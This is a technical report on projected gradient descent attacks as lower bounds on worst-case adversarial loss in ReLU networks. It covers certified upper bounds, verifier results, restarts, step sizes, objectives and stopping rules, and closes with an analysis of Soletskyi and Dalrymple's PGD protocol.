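# Projected gradient descent attacks as lower bounds on worst-case adversarial loss, and their accuracy on small networks

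## The largest output inside a perturbation ball, and how it is bounded

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack searches for inputs on which a neural network behaves badly. It starts from an input, such as a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, and changes it step by step to make one of the network's outputs as large as possible, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The attack can also maximize the network's loss, which is the penalty for a wrong answer. A slightly altered input that the network gets wrong is called an adversarial example. Researchers use PGD to attack networks, to produce training examples that make them more robust, and to measure how badly they behave in the worst case.

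The true worst case is at least as high as any value the attack reaches, but the attack gives no information about how much higher it is. That matters when someone uses the PGD value as a stand-in for the worst case. Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) did this in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, where they compared two ways of proving an upper bound on a network's output. Computing the true maximum became infeasible as their networks grew, so they measured each bound by its distance from the PGD value. They justified this by noting that they had found the PGD value very close to the true maximum on small networks.

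### The network, the ball and the exact value

The networks here are feedforward ReLU networks. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With k hidden layers, the network computes

z₀ = x

zᵢ = max(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, 0) for i = 1, …, k

f(x) = w·zₖ + a

where the matrices Wᵢ, the vectors bᵢ and w, and the number a are fixed once training ends. The function f is piecewise linear: the input space breaks up into regions, and inside each region f is an ordinary linear function.

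The perturbation ball is the set of inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, for a centre x₀ and a radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm each coordinate may change by at most ε, so the ball is a box. Under the ℓ2 norm the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε, so the ball is round. The same ε allows longer changes under ℓ∞, because with d inputs the corners of the box lie ε√d from the centre. In image work ε is usually tiny, for instance 1/255, which is one brightness level per colour channel. Soletskyi and Dalrymple used a much larger ball, centred on the origin with ε = 1. Their main data set consists of two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, so the ℓ2 ball contains one entire class.

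The exact value M is the maximum of f(x) over the ball. For a linear function f(x) = w·x + a and an ℓ∞ ball, M = f(x₀) + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign reaches this maximum. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives this as the easy case. The formula doesn't hold for networks with ReLUs, because the best direction changes from region to region.

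Several other problems reduce to this one. To find how far an output can rise above its value at x₀, one subtracts the constant f(x₀) from a. A classifier has one score gⱼ per class and picks the class with the highest score. If t is the true class, the margin of a wrong class j is gⱼ(x) − gₜ(x), which is also a ReLU network with one output and differs from the classifier only in its last-layer weights. An attack succeeds when some wrong class has a margin above zero at a point in the ball, so ten classes require nine maximisations. The adversarial loss in Raghunathan and colleagues' paper is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The smoother cross-entropy loss, which most training uses, equals log(1 + Σ exp(gⱼ − gₜ)), summed over the wrong classes. With two classes, this loss increases with the margin, so the same point maximises both, but with more classes the two maximisers can differ.

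### A point gives a lower bound, a proof gives an upper bound

M is at least f(x) for every x in the ball, simply because it is the maximum. Any single point therefore gives a lower bound, whether it came from a careful search or from a dice roll. The PGD value is the best of the points that one kind of search visited. An upper bound is a claim about all the points at once, and since there are infinitely many of them, no amount of sampling can establish it. It takes a proof. Writing B for a certified upper bound, the relation is

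PGD value ≤ M ≤ B

The lower bound from an attack, the exact maximum and a proven upper bound can all differ, even for a network with one input and two ReLUs. Take f(x) = max(x, 0) + 2·max(−x, 0) on the interval from −1 to 1. The exact maximum is 2, at x = −1. A gradient search that starts at x = 0.5 moves right and stops at the edge, x = 1, which gives a lower bound of 1. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at most 2, which gives an upper bound of 3. This upper bound is valid but loose, because no x makes both terms large together.

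A better proof gives a lower B. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replace a ReLU whose input y ranges from l to u with straight lines above and below it. The upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l), which in the toy network is (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Their weighted sum is 3/2 − x/2, whose maximum on the interval is 2, so the bound is exact here, though it almost never is on networks of realistic size. Raghunathan and colleagues get their upper bound from a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers can solve to optimality. They state that the margin any attack reaches is at most the margin of the optimal attack, which is at most the SDP value.

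A lower bound is also easier to check than a certified upper bound, because checking it only requires running the network on the point and reading the output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this annual competition do so. A submitted counterexample must lie inside the allowed set with no tolerance, and the organisers recompute the output themselves. They keep a separate category for counterexamples that break the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, since rounding could account for those. A certified bound depends on both the mathematics and the code that carries it out. The organisers do not yet ask tools for proofs that a third party could check, but they name this as a longer-term goal.

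The choice between a lower and an upper bound also matters in training. Adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues object that this rewards a network for weights on which the attack does badly, whether or not the worst case has improved. Minimising an upper bound instead steers the optimiser away from weights where the bound is loose, because a loose bound raises the objective.

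### What studies report, and which way PGD errs

Some studies report the maximum as an output, a margin or a loss. More report robust error, the share of test inputs whose perturbation ball contains a point that the network misclassifies, including inputs it misclassifies without any perturbation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls this adversarial error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Others report minimum adversarial distortion, the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls this distance the "maximum allowable disturbance".

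| Reported quantity | PGD gives | A certificate gives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output, margin or loss | lower bound | upper bound |
| Robust error | lower bound | upper bound |
| Robust accuracy | upper bound | lower bound |
| Minimum adversarial distortion | upper bound | lower bound |

An attack gives a lower bound on robust error, as it does on the maximum, because any adversarial example it misses is not counted. Raghunathan and colleagues report a network that misclassifies 4.2% of clean test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and has a certificate proving that no attack with ε = 0.1 can raise the error above 35%. The network's true robust error at that ε is therefore between 4.2% and 35%.

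PGD's lower bound on the largest margin gives an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the radius ε at which the largest margin first reaches zero. The largest margin never falls as ε grows, because a bigger ball contains the smaller one. PGD underestimates the margin at each radius, so its estimate reaches zero at a larger radius. A certified bound overestimates the margin, so the radius it gives is too small. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were smaller than the exact ones by a factor of two to three.

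Notation can also cause confusion, because many papers define the margin the other way round, as the true class's score minus the wrong class's, and look for its minimum. The attack is the same and its value changes only in sign, but the PGD value is then an *upper* bound on the minimum and the certificate is a lower bound.

### Why exact answers are scarce

Deciding whether any point in the ball pushes a ReLU network's output past a given threshold is NP-complete, a result Weng and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sinha and colleagues (2018). Nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable on all networks as they grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

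One of the competition's benchmarks shows why. Its proposer converts logical formulas in true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, each with a single hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 per variable. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied, and a second output rises above zero whenever an input is not 0 or 1. Finding an input that makes the first output 1 and keeps the second at zero is therefore the same as solving the formula, and satisfiability of such formulas is the textbook example of a hard problem.

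Approximating the answer is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum ℓ1 distortion of a network with n neurons to within a factor of about ln n. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum itself within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including PGD, can guarantee reaching even a thousandth of M on every network. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, the exponent in the running time must grow with the input dimension. These are all worst-case results, so how PGD does on the networks people actually train has to be tested empirically.

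For a particular network and ball, most of the computation comes from the unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues call a unit stably active if its input is never negative anywhere in the ball, and stably inactive if its input is never positive. Stable units act as linear functions in the ball and add very little computation. An unstable unit is on in some parts of the ball and off in others, and an exact method may have to consider both cases. With m unstable units there are up to 2ᵐ on-off patterns, and within each pattern f is linear and easy to maximise. Both units in the toy network above are unstable. Splitting the ball at x = 0 gives a maximum of 1 on one side and 2 on the other, so M = 2.

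Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs this way because, at a small ε, they could show that a large fraction of the units were stable. A tool called ReluSplitter makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that stable units become unstable, without changing the function the network computes.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim such as "f never exceeds B on this set", and tries to determine whether the claim is true. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample. Some complete verifiers encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Others use branch and bound, which computes a quick bound and, where it is too loose, splits the problem into smaller pieces and repeats. An incomplete verifier skips the splitting and works with a simpler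 set that contains all the outputs the network can produce. This is fast, but the set also contains outputs the network cannot produce, so the verifier sometimes has to return "unknown". The SDP bound is incomplete, as is α-CROWN, which adjusts the straight lines around each ReLU to make the bound as low as it can. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit is in effect incomplete too.

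Complete verifiers have improved a great deal. In 2018 Weng and colleagues wrote that checking a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units around one data point might take a few hours. The competition still uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, and in 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions about them with a limit of 116 seconds per question. That year's networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, including all 18 on the largest network, though some of those 18 concern changes to a single pixel. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 questions, after the proposers had removed those that a basic bound could answer.

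For comparison, one entrant ran only a PGD attack followed by CROWN (the untuned version of the method) and α-CROWN. It proved 120 of the 121 true claims about a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of the 139 about the collision-avoidance networks. The share of true claims that an incomplete verifier fails to prove depends heavily on the problem.

Some of the remaining failures occur on ordinary networks. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994. For one network it certified 66.04% of the test images and timed out on 6.58%, so the robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so even with a state-of-the-art complete verifier, the figures do not settle which of the two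 networks is more robust.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty when the ball is large. Soletskyi and Dalrymple ran α,β-CROWN on their own trained networks, with the ball covering an entire class. It took 0.4 seconds on a network with 5 inputs and 30 hidden units, but 7,484 seconds (just over two hours) on one with 10 inputs and 60 hidden units. They list no time for larger networks. The SDP bound took 2.4 seconds on the 10-input network.

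Each of these runs determines only whether M exceeds one threshold. Finding M itself takes a binary search between a known lower bound and a known upper bound, and the runs tend to get harder as the threshold approaches M. Solving the MILP for the maximum directly avoids this search, but the problem still contains the same unstable units.

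## How projected gradient descent finds a lower bound

The standard PGD attack comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Goodfellow and colleagues had already attacked classifiers in 2014 with one large step along the sign of the gradient, and Kurakin and colleagues had used many smaller steps in 2016. Mądry and colleagues treated the repeated version as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. They started it from random points and restarted it up to 100,000 times around the same image to see how much the results varied. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because optimisation methods usually minimise.

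### The algorithm

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of the attack, which in this report's notation is as follows.

1. Pick a random point x in the perturbation ball.
2. Compute the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the output rises fastest. This takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.
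3. Move x uphill by a step of size α.
4. If the step has left the ball, project: replace x by the nearest point of the ball.
5. Evaluate f at x, and record the point if it beats the best so far.
6. Go back to 2, until a fixed number of steps has passed or the value has stopped rising.
7. Restart from another random point, as often as the computing budget allows, and return the best point of all the runs.

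For an ℓ∞ ball the update is

x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇f(x)), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by α. This step raises a linear function as much as any step can without changing a coordinate by more than α. Clipping then moves any coordinate outside its allowed range back to the nearest limit.

For an ℓ2 ball the attack divides the gradient by its length and, if necessary, shrinks the total change back to length ε:

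y = x + α·∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂

x ← x₀ + (y − x₀)·min(1, ε/‖y − x₀‖₂)

Suppose the ball has radius 1 around the origin, α is 0.5, the current point is (0.8, 0) and the gradient there is (3, 4). The ℓ∞ update moves to (1.3, 0.5) and clips this to (1, 0.5). The ℓ2 update moves to (1.1, 0.4), which has length 1.17, and rescales it to about (0.94, 0.34). Attacks on images also clip every pixel to the valid brightness range.

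Every recorded point lies in the ball, so the lower bound is valid even if a bad step size or an unlucky starting point makes it weak. The attack has to record the best point because a step can overshoot and reduce the loss.

### Where a run ends

The gradient is constant inside each linear region of a ReLU network. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) shows that, except in degenerate cases, neighbouring regions differ in the state of a single ReLU. The attack therefore changes direction only when a ReLU switches on or off, or when projection keeps it inside the ball.

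In *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), an idealised, continuous version of this path stops when either the gradient is zero or the point is on the surface of the ball and the gradient points straight out of it. In either case, the search may have reached a lower peak or a saddle point (a peak in some directions and a dip in others) instead of the highest point. The paper proposes escaping saddle points by moving in the direction in which the function curves upward most. This can't help in flat parts of a ReLU network, because the output has no curvature inside a linear region.

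A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the path leads to that peak. A run finds M only if it starts in the basin of the highest peak. If a random start falls in that basin with probability p, then at least one of n independent runs finds M with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

### A worked example

Take a network with d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = Σᵢ [relu(xᵢ) + 3·relu(−xᵢ − 0.6)]

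where relu(y) means max(y, 0). The ball is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. With one input, the function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, is flat between −0.6 and 0, and rises again to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 as x goes from −0.6 down to −1. The exact value is 1.2.

| Random start | Probability | Where the run ends | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| between −1 and −0.6 | 0.2 | x = −1 | 1.2 |
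| between −0.6 and 0 | 0.3 | where it started | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | x = 1 | 1 |

No choice of step size changes these odds, because the gradient points right from any positive start and is zero on the flat stretch. Restarts do help, and ten of them reach the exact value with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Starting from the centre instead of a random point would be the worst choice here, because common software sets the derivative of a ReLU to zero at zero, so the run would never leave the value 0.

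With 40 inputs, the network has 80 ReLUs, all unstable. The inputs don't interact, so the exact value is 40 × 1.2 = 48. The sign step updates each coordinate separately, and each one ends up contributing 1.2, 1 or 0 with the probabilities in the table. The average contribution is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.74 per coordinate, so a run averages 29.6, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The best of 256 independent runs is about 38, roughly a fifth below the exact value.

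More restarts hardly help. Over 256 runs, each coordinate is practically certain to reach −1 at least once, but a run reaches 48 only if all 40 coordinates reach −1 in that run. That requires every coordinate to start in the fifth of its range that leads to −1, which has a probability of 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

This function is built for illustration, and its maximum is clear from the formula. The attack would do much better with a small change. Runs that start from random corners of the box would average 44, because no coordinate would then start on the flat stretch. Real networks mix their inputs, and a gradient search may find their peaks more easily.

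### What restarts find on real networks

Mądry and colleagues searched for high peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that much higher peaks, if they exist, are hard to find with gradients. They also said that their experiments don't rule out isolated peaks of this kind.

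In the worked example, the single-run values also form one hump, around 29.6, and the best of 100,000 runs would be about 41. A histogram of them would look just as reassuring, even though it would contain nothing near 48. Clustered values show that more restarts of the same search are unlikely to find a much higher value, but not that the search has found M.

Extra computation makes attacks on adversarially trained networks slightly stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked their own MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and measured the following accuracy under each attack.

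| | 1 run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figures prove that the single runs had missed adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues ran larger attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry's group had set as a public challenge. A tuned attack with 50 restarts of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 89.03%. With 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps, 360 times as much computation, accuracy fell to 88.21%.

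### Step size

A run ends before it reaches its peak if the steps are too small, and keeps jumping over the peak if they are too large. A common setting for ℓ∞ attacks is a constant step of about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found this suboptimal on every data set and model they had tried over a year. They usually start with a step size of 0.1, divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters, and use the Adam optimiser to scale each step. They stress that these settings need tuning for each network.

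*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a variant that tunes the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if neither the best value nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving it returns to the best point found so far. Auto-PGD therefore explores the ball early in a run and later climbs toward a single local maximum.

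In a comparison on four robust networks, ordinary PGD with an added momentum term tended to level off below the loss that Auto-PGD reached, even with 1,000 steps. The comparison used seven fixed step sizes for ordinary PGD, from 2ε down to ε/100. So a run that has stopped improving may simply have the wrong step size.

### Choice of objective

When the quantity of interest is a single output, the attack can follow that output's gradient directly. A classifier's error on an input is 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and one must choose a smoother substitute for the attack to increase. The lower bound is still valid as long as one evaluates the error itself at the point the attack finds.

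The two usual substitutes are the cross-entropy loss and the largest margin, meaning the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. Cross-entropy has a weakness when the network is very confident. Its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − pₜ)·∇gₜ + Σ pⱼ·∇gⱼ

where t is the true class, the sum runs over the wrong classes, g is a class's score and p is the probability the network assigns to it. As pₜ approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero. The sign step doesn't mind small gradients, but computers round very small ones to exactly zero, and then the attack stands still.

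Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every component of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found almost no adversarial examples. They then divided all the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, and the same attack found far more.

The margin's gradient doesn't vanish in this way, though extreme rescaling could still cause problems. Croce and Hein therefore also proposed dividing the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels any rescaling. Averaged over 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the best ordinary PGD variant left a robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. Replacing ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD lowered these figures only to 54.00% and 49.46%. The objective mattered much more than the step-size rule in this comparison, partly because some defences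 worked by hiding gradients. Gowal and colleagues found little difference between cross-entropy and the margin on most of their models.

A better objective can't always fix the gradient. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. The resulting networks had smaller gradients that changed direction erratically from one point to the next. On a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for the same architecture with ordinary training. But adversarial examples made on ordinary networks still often fooled the new ones, so the ball still contained high-loss points that PGD on the new networks was failing to find.

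The margin can also have several peaks, even when the scores are linear, because it is the maximum over several wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input and three classes, where the margin rises towards both ends of the interval but only the left end is misclassified. A run from a random start moves away from the left end half the time, so the attack succeeds with probability 50% in one run and 75% in two.

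Cross-entropy has the same problem. You and Lee (2025) prove in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that it is a convex function of the scores, so on a linear network it is also convex in the input. Convex functions are easy to minimise but can be hard to maximise, because they can have a separate local maximum at every corner of a box.

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, attacks each wrong class in a separate run. In the three-class example, this always succeeds within two runs. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. When an adversarial example existed, two runs on the margin found one 96.16% of the time, or 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable, while MultiTargeted always found one. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a related attack by Ma and colleagues,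 which climbs only one of the margin's two terms for the first half of a run, and the other term after a restart.

### Why PGD is exact on linear functions

If f(x) = w·x + a, the gradient is w everywhere, so PGD cannot get stuck below the maximum. In an ℓ∞ ball, PGD from any start reaches the corner where f equals M once the number of steps times α is at least 2ε. In an ℓ2 ball, the point moves along the surface towards x₀ + εw/‖w‖₂, where the value is f(x₀) + ε‖w‖₂, and gets arbitrarily close to it with enough steps.

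The same holds for a ReLU network in which every unit is stable in the ball, since the network is then linear there. Gowal and colleagues prove that if a classifier's scores are linear in the ball, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack with one run per wrong class. There is no such guarantee with the margin or cross-entropy. Exact linearity is not necessary for PGD to succeed. If each component of the gradient keeps the same non-zero sign throughout an ℓ∞ ball, the sign step still moves toward the best corner, even if ReLUs switch along the way. The search fails in the worked example because every component of the gradient changes sign within the ball.

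Gowal and colleagues expect MultiTargeted to work well on networks that are only close to linear. They have some evidence for this but have not proved it. To measure linearity, they collected gradients at 100 random points around each test image and checked how far these pointed in the same few directions. Robust CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear by this measure, and the smallest of three MNIST networks was the most linear of the three. With equal computation, MultiTargeted did better than ordinary PGD on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, reducing accuracy to 44.05% compared with 44.51% for PGD. It did slightly worse on the less linear MNIST network, where accuracy was 88.43% compared with 88.21% for PGD. Gowal and colleagues think many restarts matter more there. Mądry and colleagues note that at small ε the loss is often so close to linear that a single step finds nearly the same points as PGD.

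How many ReLUs can change state depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) counted these unstable units in CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. They found 65.5% were unstable after adversarial training, but 1.18% in a network trained to be easy to certify. These shares are upper limits because the crude bound used to identify unstable units can overcount them. A unit that switches also needn't change the function's slope much.

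A unit that is unstable in a small ball is also unstable in any larger ball containing it, so the linear argument supports PGD best at the tiny radii common in image work. It gives much less support in a ball as large as Soletskyi and Dalrymple's, which covers an entire class.

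## When the search stops, and what the stopping tolerance guarantees

The PGD update doesn't show whether the search has reached M, so the person running the attack must decide when to stop. Most attacks run for a fixed number of steps, such as the 40 or 100 that Mądry and colleagues used. Every input then gets the same computation, which makes results easy to compare, but a run may end while the loss is still rising. The steps should at least be large and numerous enough to cross the ball. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that 12 steps of size ε/6 in one direction reach the surface of an ℓ∞ ball from any starting point in it. When they trained networks against attacks of 10 to 40 such steps, steps beyond the number needed to reach the surface added little or no robustness.

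The alternative is to stop once the attack's best value has risen by no more than a stopping tolerance over a set number of recent steps. Slow climbs then get more steps than quick ones. The check has to cover many steps, because a single step can overshoot and lower the value for a while before the search recovers.

### Soletskyi and Dalrymple's protocol

Soletskyi and Dalrymple use a rule of this second kind. For each network, their attack does the following.

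1. Draw 256 random points inside the perturbation ball.
2. Find the largest output in the batch, maxⱼ f(xⱼ), and compute its gradient with respect to each point.
3. Move the points uphill with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, and project them back onto the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest output has not risen for 100 steps, within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.
5. Return the largest output in the batch as the PGD value.

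Adam keeps two running averages for every coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves each coordinate by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Soletskyi and Dalrymple use the standard settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which determine how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages. They repeat each experiment on ten networks. They say that PGD comes very close to the exact value on small networks "up to the stopping tolerance", so the strength of this claim depends on what that tolerance guarantees.

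### What the tolerance controls

Let P be the height of the peak that a run is climbing. The attack shortfall then has two parts:

M − PGD value = (M − P) + (P − PGD value)

The tolerance affects only the second part, the height still missing on the current peak, and doesn't strictly limit even that. Suppose every 100 steps close a share q of the remaining distance to the top. If the last 100 steps gained less than the tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the distance left is less than 10⁻⁴ × (1 − q)/q. This bound is 10⁻⁴ when q = 1/2, but about 10⁻², a hundred times the tolerance, when q = 1/100.

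Such slow climbs are unlikely on a steady slope with these settings. At a learning rate of 0.01, a coordinate whose gradient stays constant takes about 100 steps to move a distance of 1, the radius of Soletskyi and Dalrymple's ball. A stall therefore usually means that the point is in a flat region, at the edge of the ball, or oscillating across a ridge. Oscillation keeps the point below the top of the ridge, and a smaller step fixes this. The tolerance is also an absolute number. Dividing all of a network's outputs by 1,000 doesn't move the maximiser, but some gains that would have kept the search going now fall below the tolerance.

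The first part, M − P, depends on where the run starts, and tightening the tolerance does not reduce it. On the one-input function from the previous section, a run from x = 0.5 ends at the lower peak and returns 1, which is 0.2 below the maximum, whether the tolerance is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹². A run that starts on the flat stretch returns 0 at any tolerance.

### One climb instead of 256

The protocol seems to include 256 restarts, but the formula printed in its appendix doesn't work that way. What follows is a calculation from that formula and not something Soletskyi and Dalrymple report, and their code may differ from it. The update is

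xᵢ ← Π(xᵢ + η·∇ maxⱼ f(xⱼ))

where Π is the projection, η is the learning rate, and the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ. The largest output in the batch depends only on the point that produces it. Nudging any other point leaves the maximum unchanged, so the gradient for the other 255 points is zero. Adam doesn't move a point that has never had a non-zero gradient. The leading point climbs, its lead grows, and the rest stay where they were drawn. A second point starts to move only if the leader overshoots and falls below it.

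So the printed attack is roughly one climb from the best of 256 random samples. This is stronger than one climb from a random point, because a high start is more likely to be on the slope of a high peak, but weaker than 256 climbs. In the 40-input version of the example, the correlation between the height of a start and the height its climb reaches is about 0.69. One climb from the highest of 256 starts reaches about 36 on average, compared with 29.6 from a random start and 38 for the best of 256 climbs.

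A small change to the code, differentiating the sum of the 256 outputs instead of their maximum, would remove the difference because each point would then receive its own gradient and climb. The stopping rule would still track only the point with the highest output, so a point on its way to a higher peak would have to surpass that output before 100 steps passed without progress.

### Adam on a round ball

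The printed protocol has a second problem, which affects only the ℓ2 ball. Suppose the gradient has the same value g everywhere, as it does for a linear function. Adam's average of the gradients is then g, and the square root of its average of the squared gradients is |g|, component by component. Adam divides the first by the second, which leaves only the signs, so the point moves along sign(g).

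In an ℓ∞ ball this is the ideal direction, since it leads to the corner where a linear function is largest. In an ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the change back to length ε after each step without turning it, and the point settles where its displacement from the centre is parallel to sign(g). If no component of g is zero, the output there exceeds its value at the centre by

ε‖g‖₁/√d

where d is the number of inputs. The best point in the ball lies along g itself and exceeds the centre by ε‖g‖₂, which is always at least as large. The two are equal only if all components of g have the same size.

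With four inputs, ε = 1, g = (9, 3, 3, 1) and an output of 0 at the centre, the maximum output is 10, at (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). Adam settles at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the output is 8. The output no longer rises there, so the stopping rule ends the run with an error of 2, which is 20,000 times the tolerance. Restarts don't reveal the error, because every start leads to the same point.

Adam's shortfall depends on how uneven the gradient is. If the gradient's components are independent draws from a normal distribution and the number of inputs, d, is large, Adam settles at about 80% of the achievable rise. If one component is much larger than the others, the share approaches 1/√d, which is 16% for 40 inputs. The ordinary ℓ2 update from the previous section avoids this shortfall because dividing the whole gradient by its length keeps its direction.

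In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and Adam's averages include older gradients, so these percentages are only a guide. Adam still settles where the *rescaled* gradient points straight out of the ball, whereas at a smooth local maximum on the surface the gradient itself points straight out. Shortfalls this large would stand out in any comparison with exact values, so either the code differs from the printed formula, or the small networks that Soletskyi and Dalrymple checked had fairly even gradients, or they checked only ℓ∞ balls.

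### The first-order gap

A better stopping test looks at the gradient at the current point instead of at recent progress. It replaces f by the linear function that has the same value and slope at x, and computes the most that this linear model could still gain anywhere in the ball. Wang and colleagues call this quantity the First-Order Stationary Condition, and adapted it from a measure that Frank and Wolfe introduced in 1956. As a formula, the first-order gap at x is

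c(x) = max ⟨y − x, ∇f(x)⟩ over all y in the ball

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. For an ℓ∞ ball with centre x₀ this equals

c(x) = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, ∇f(x)⟩

Wang and colleagues derive this form and note that their method also applies to other norms. For an ℓ2 ball the same derivation gives

c(x) = ε‖∇f(x)‖₂ − ⟨x − x₀, ∇f(x)⟩

The first term is the most a linear function with this slope can rise above its value at the centre, and the second is how much of that rise the current point already has. The gap is never negative, because y = x is always allowed. It has the same units as f, and it takes almost no extra computation because the attack already computes the gradient. In the four-input example, the gap at Adam's resting point is 10 − 8 = 2, exactly the remaining height that the stopping rule did not detect.

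Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. They sorted the results of a ten-step attack into 20 groups by their gap, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with smaller gaps had higher average loss and lower network accuracy. They also followed 20 individual attacks step by step. In every attack the gap fell consistently towards zero, but the loss settled at widely different values. The loss alone therefore doesn't show whether an attack has finished, because there is no common level it should reach. They then used the gap as a stopping rule in adversarial training, ending the attack on a training image once its gap was below a threshold. They lowered this threshold from 0.5 to zero as training proceeded.

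A large gap can also be a sign of a difficult loss surface. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a popular variant of adversarial training, proves for the case of one input that if an attack has taken enough steps to reach the edge of the ball and its gap is still positive, the gradient must have changed direction on the way.

A gap of zero proves that the attack has found M only if f is concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere or is straight. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for every y in the ball

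f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨y − x, ∇f(x)⟩

Taking the maximum of both sides over the ball gives M ≤ f(x) + c(x), so the PGD value plus the gap is a certified upper bound. Linear functions are concave, and so is a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose output weights are all zero or negative. Ordinary training produces output weights of both signs, and the function can then rise above its tangent elsewhere in the ball. In the one-input example, the gap is zero at x = 1, where the gradient points out of the interval, and on the flat stretch, where the gradient vanishes, but the maximum lies elsewhere. For a convex function the inequality is reversed, so f(x) + c(x) is another *lower* bound on M.

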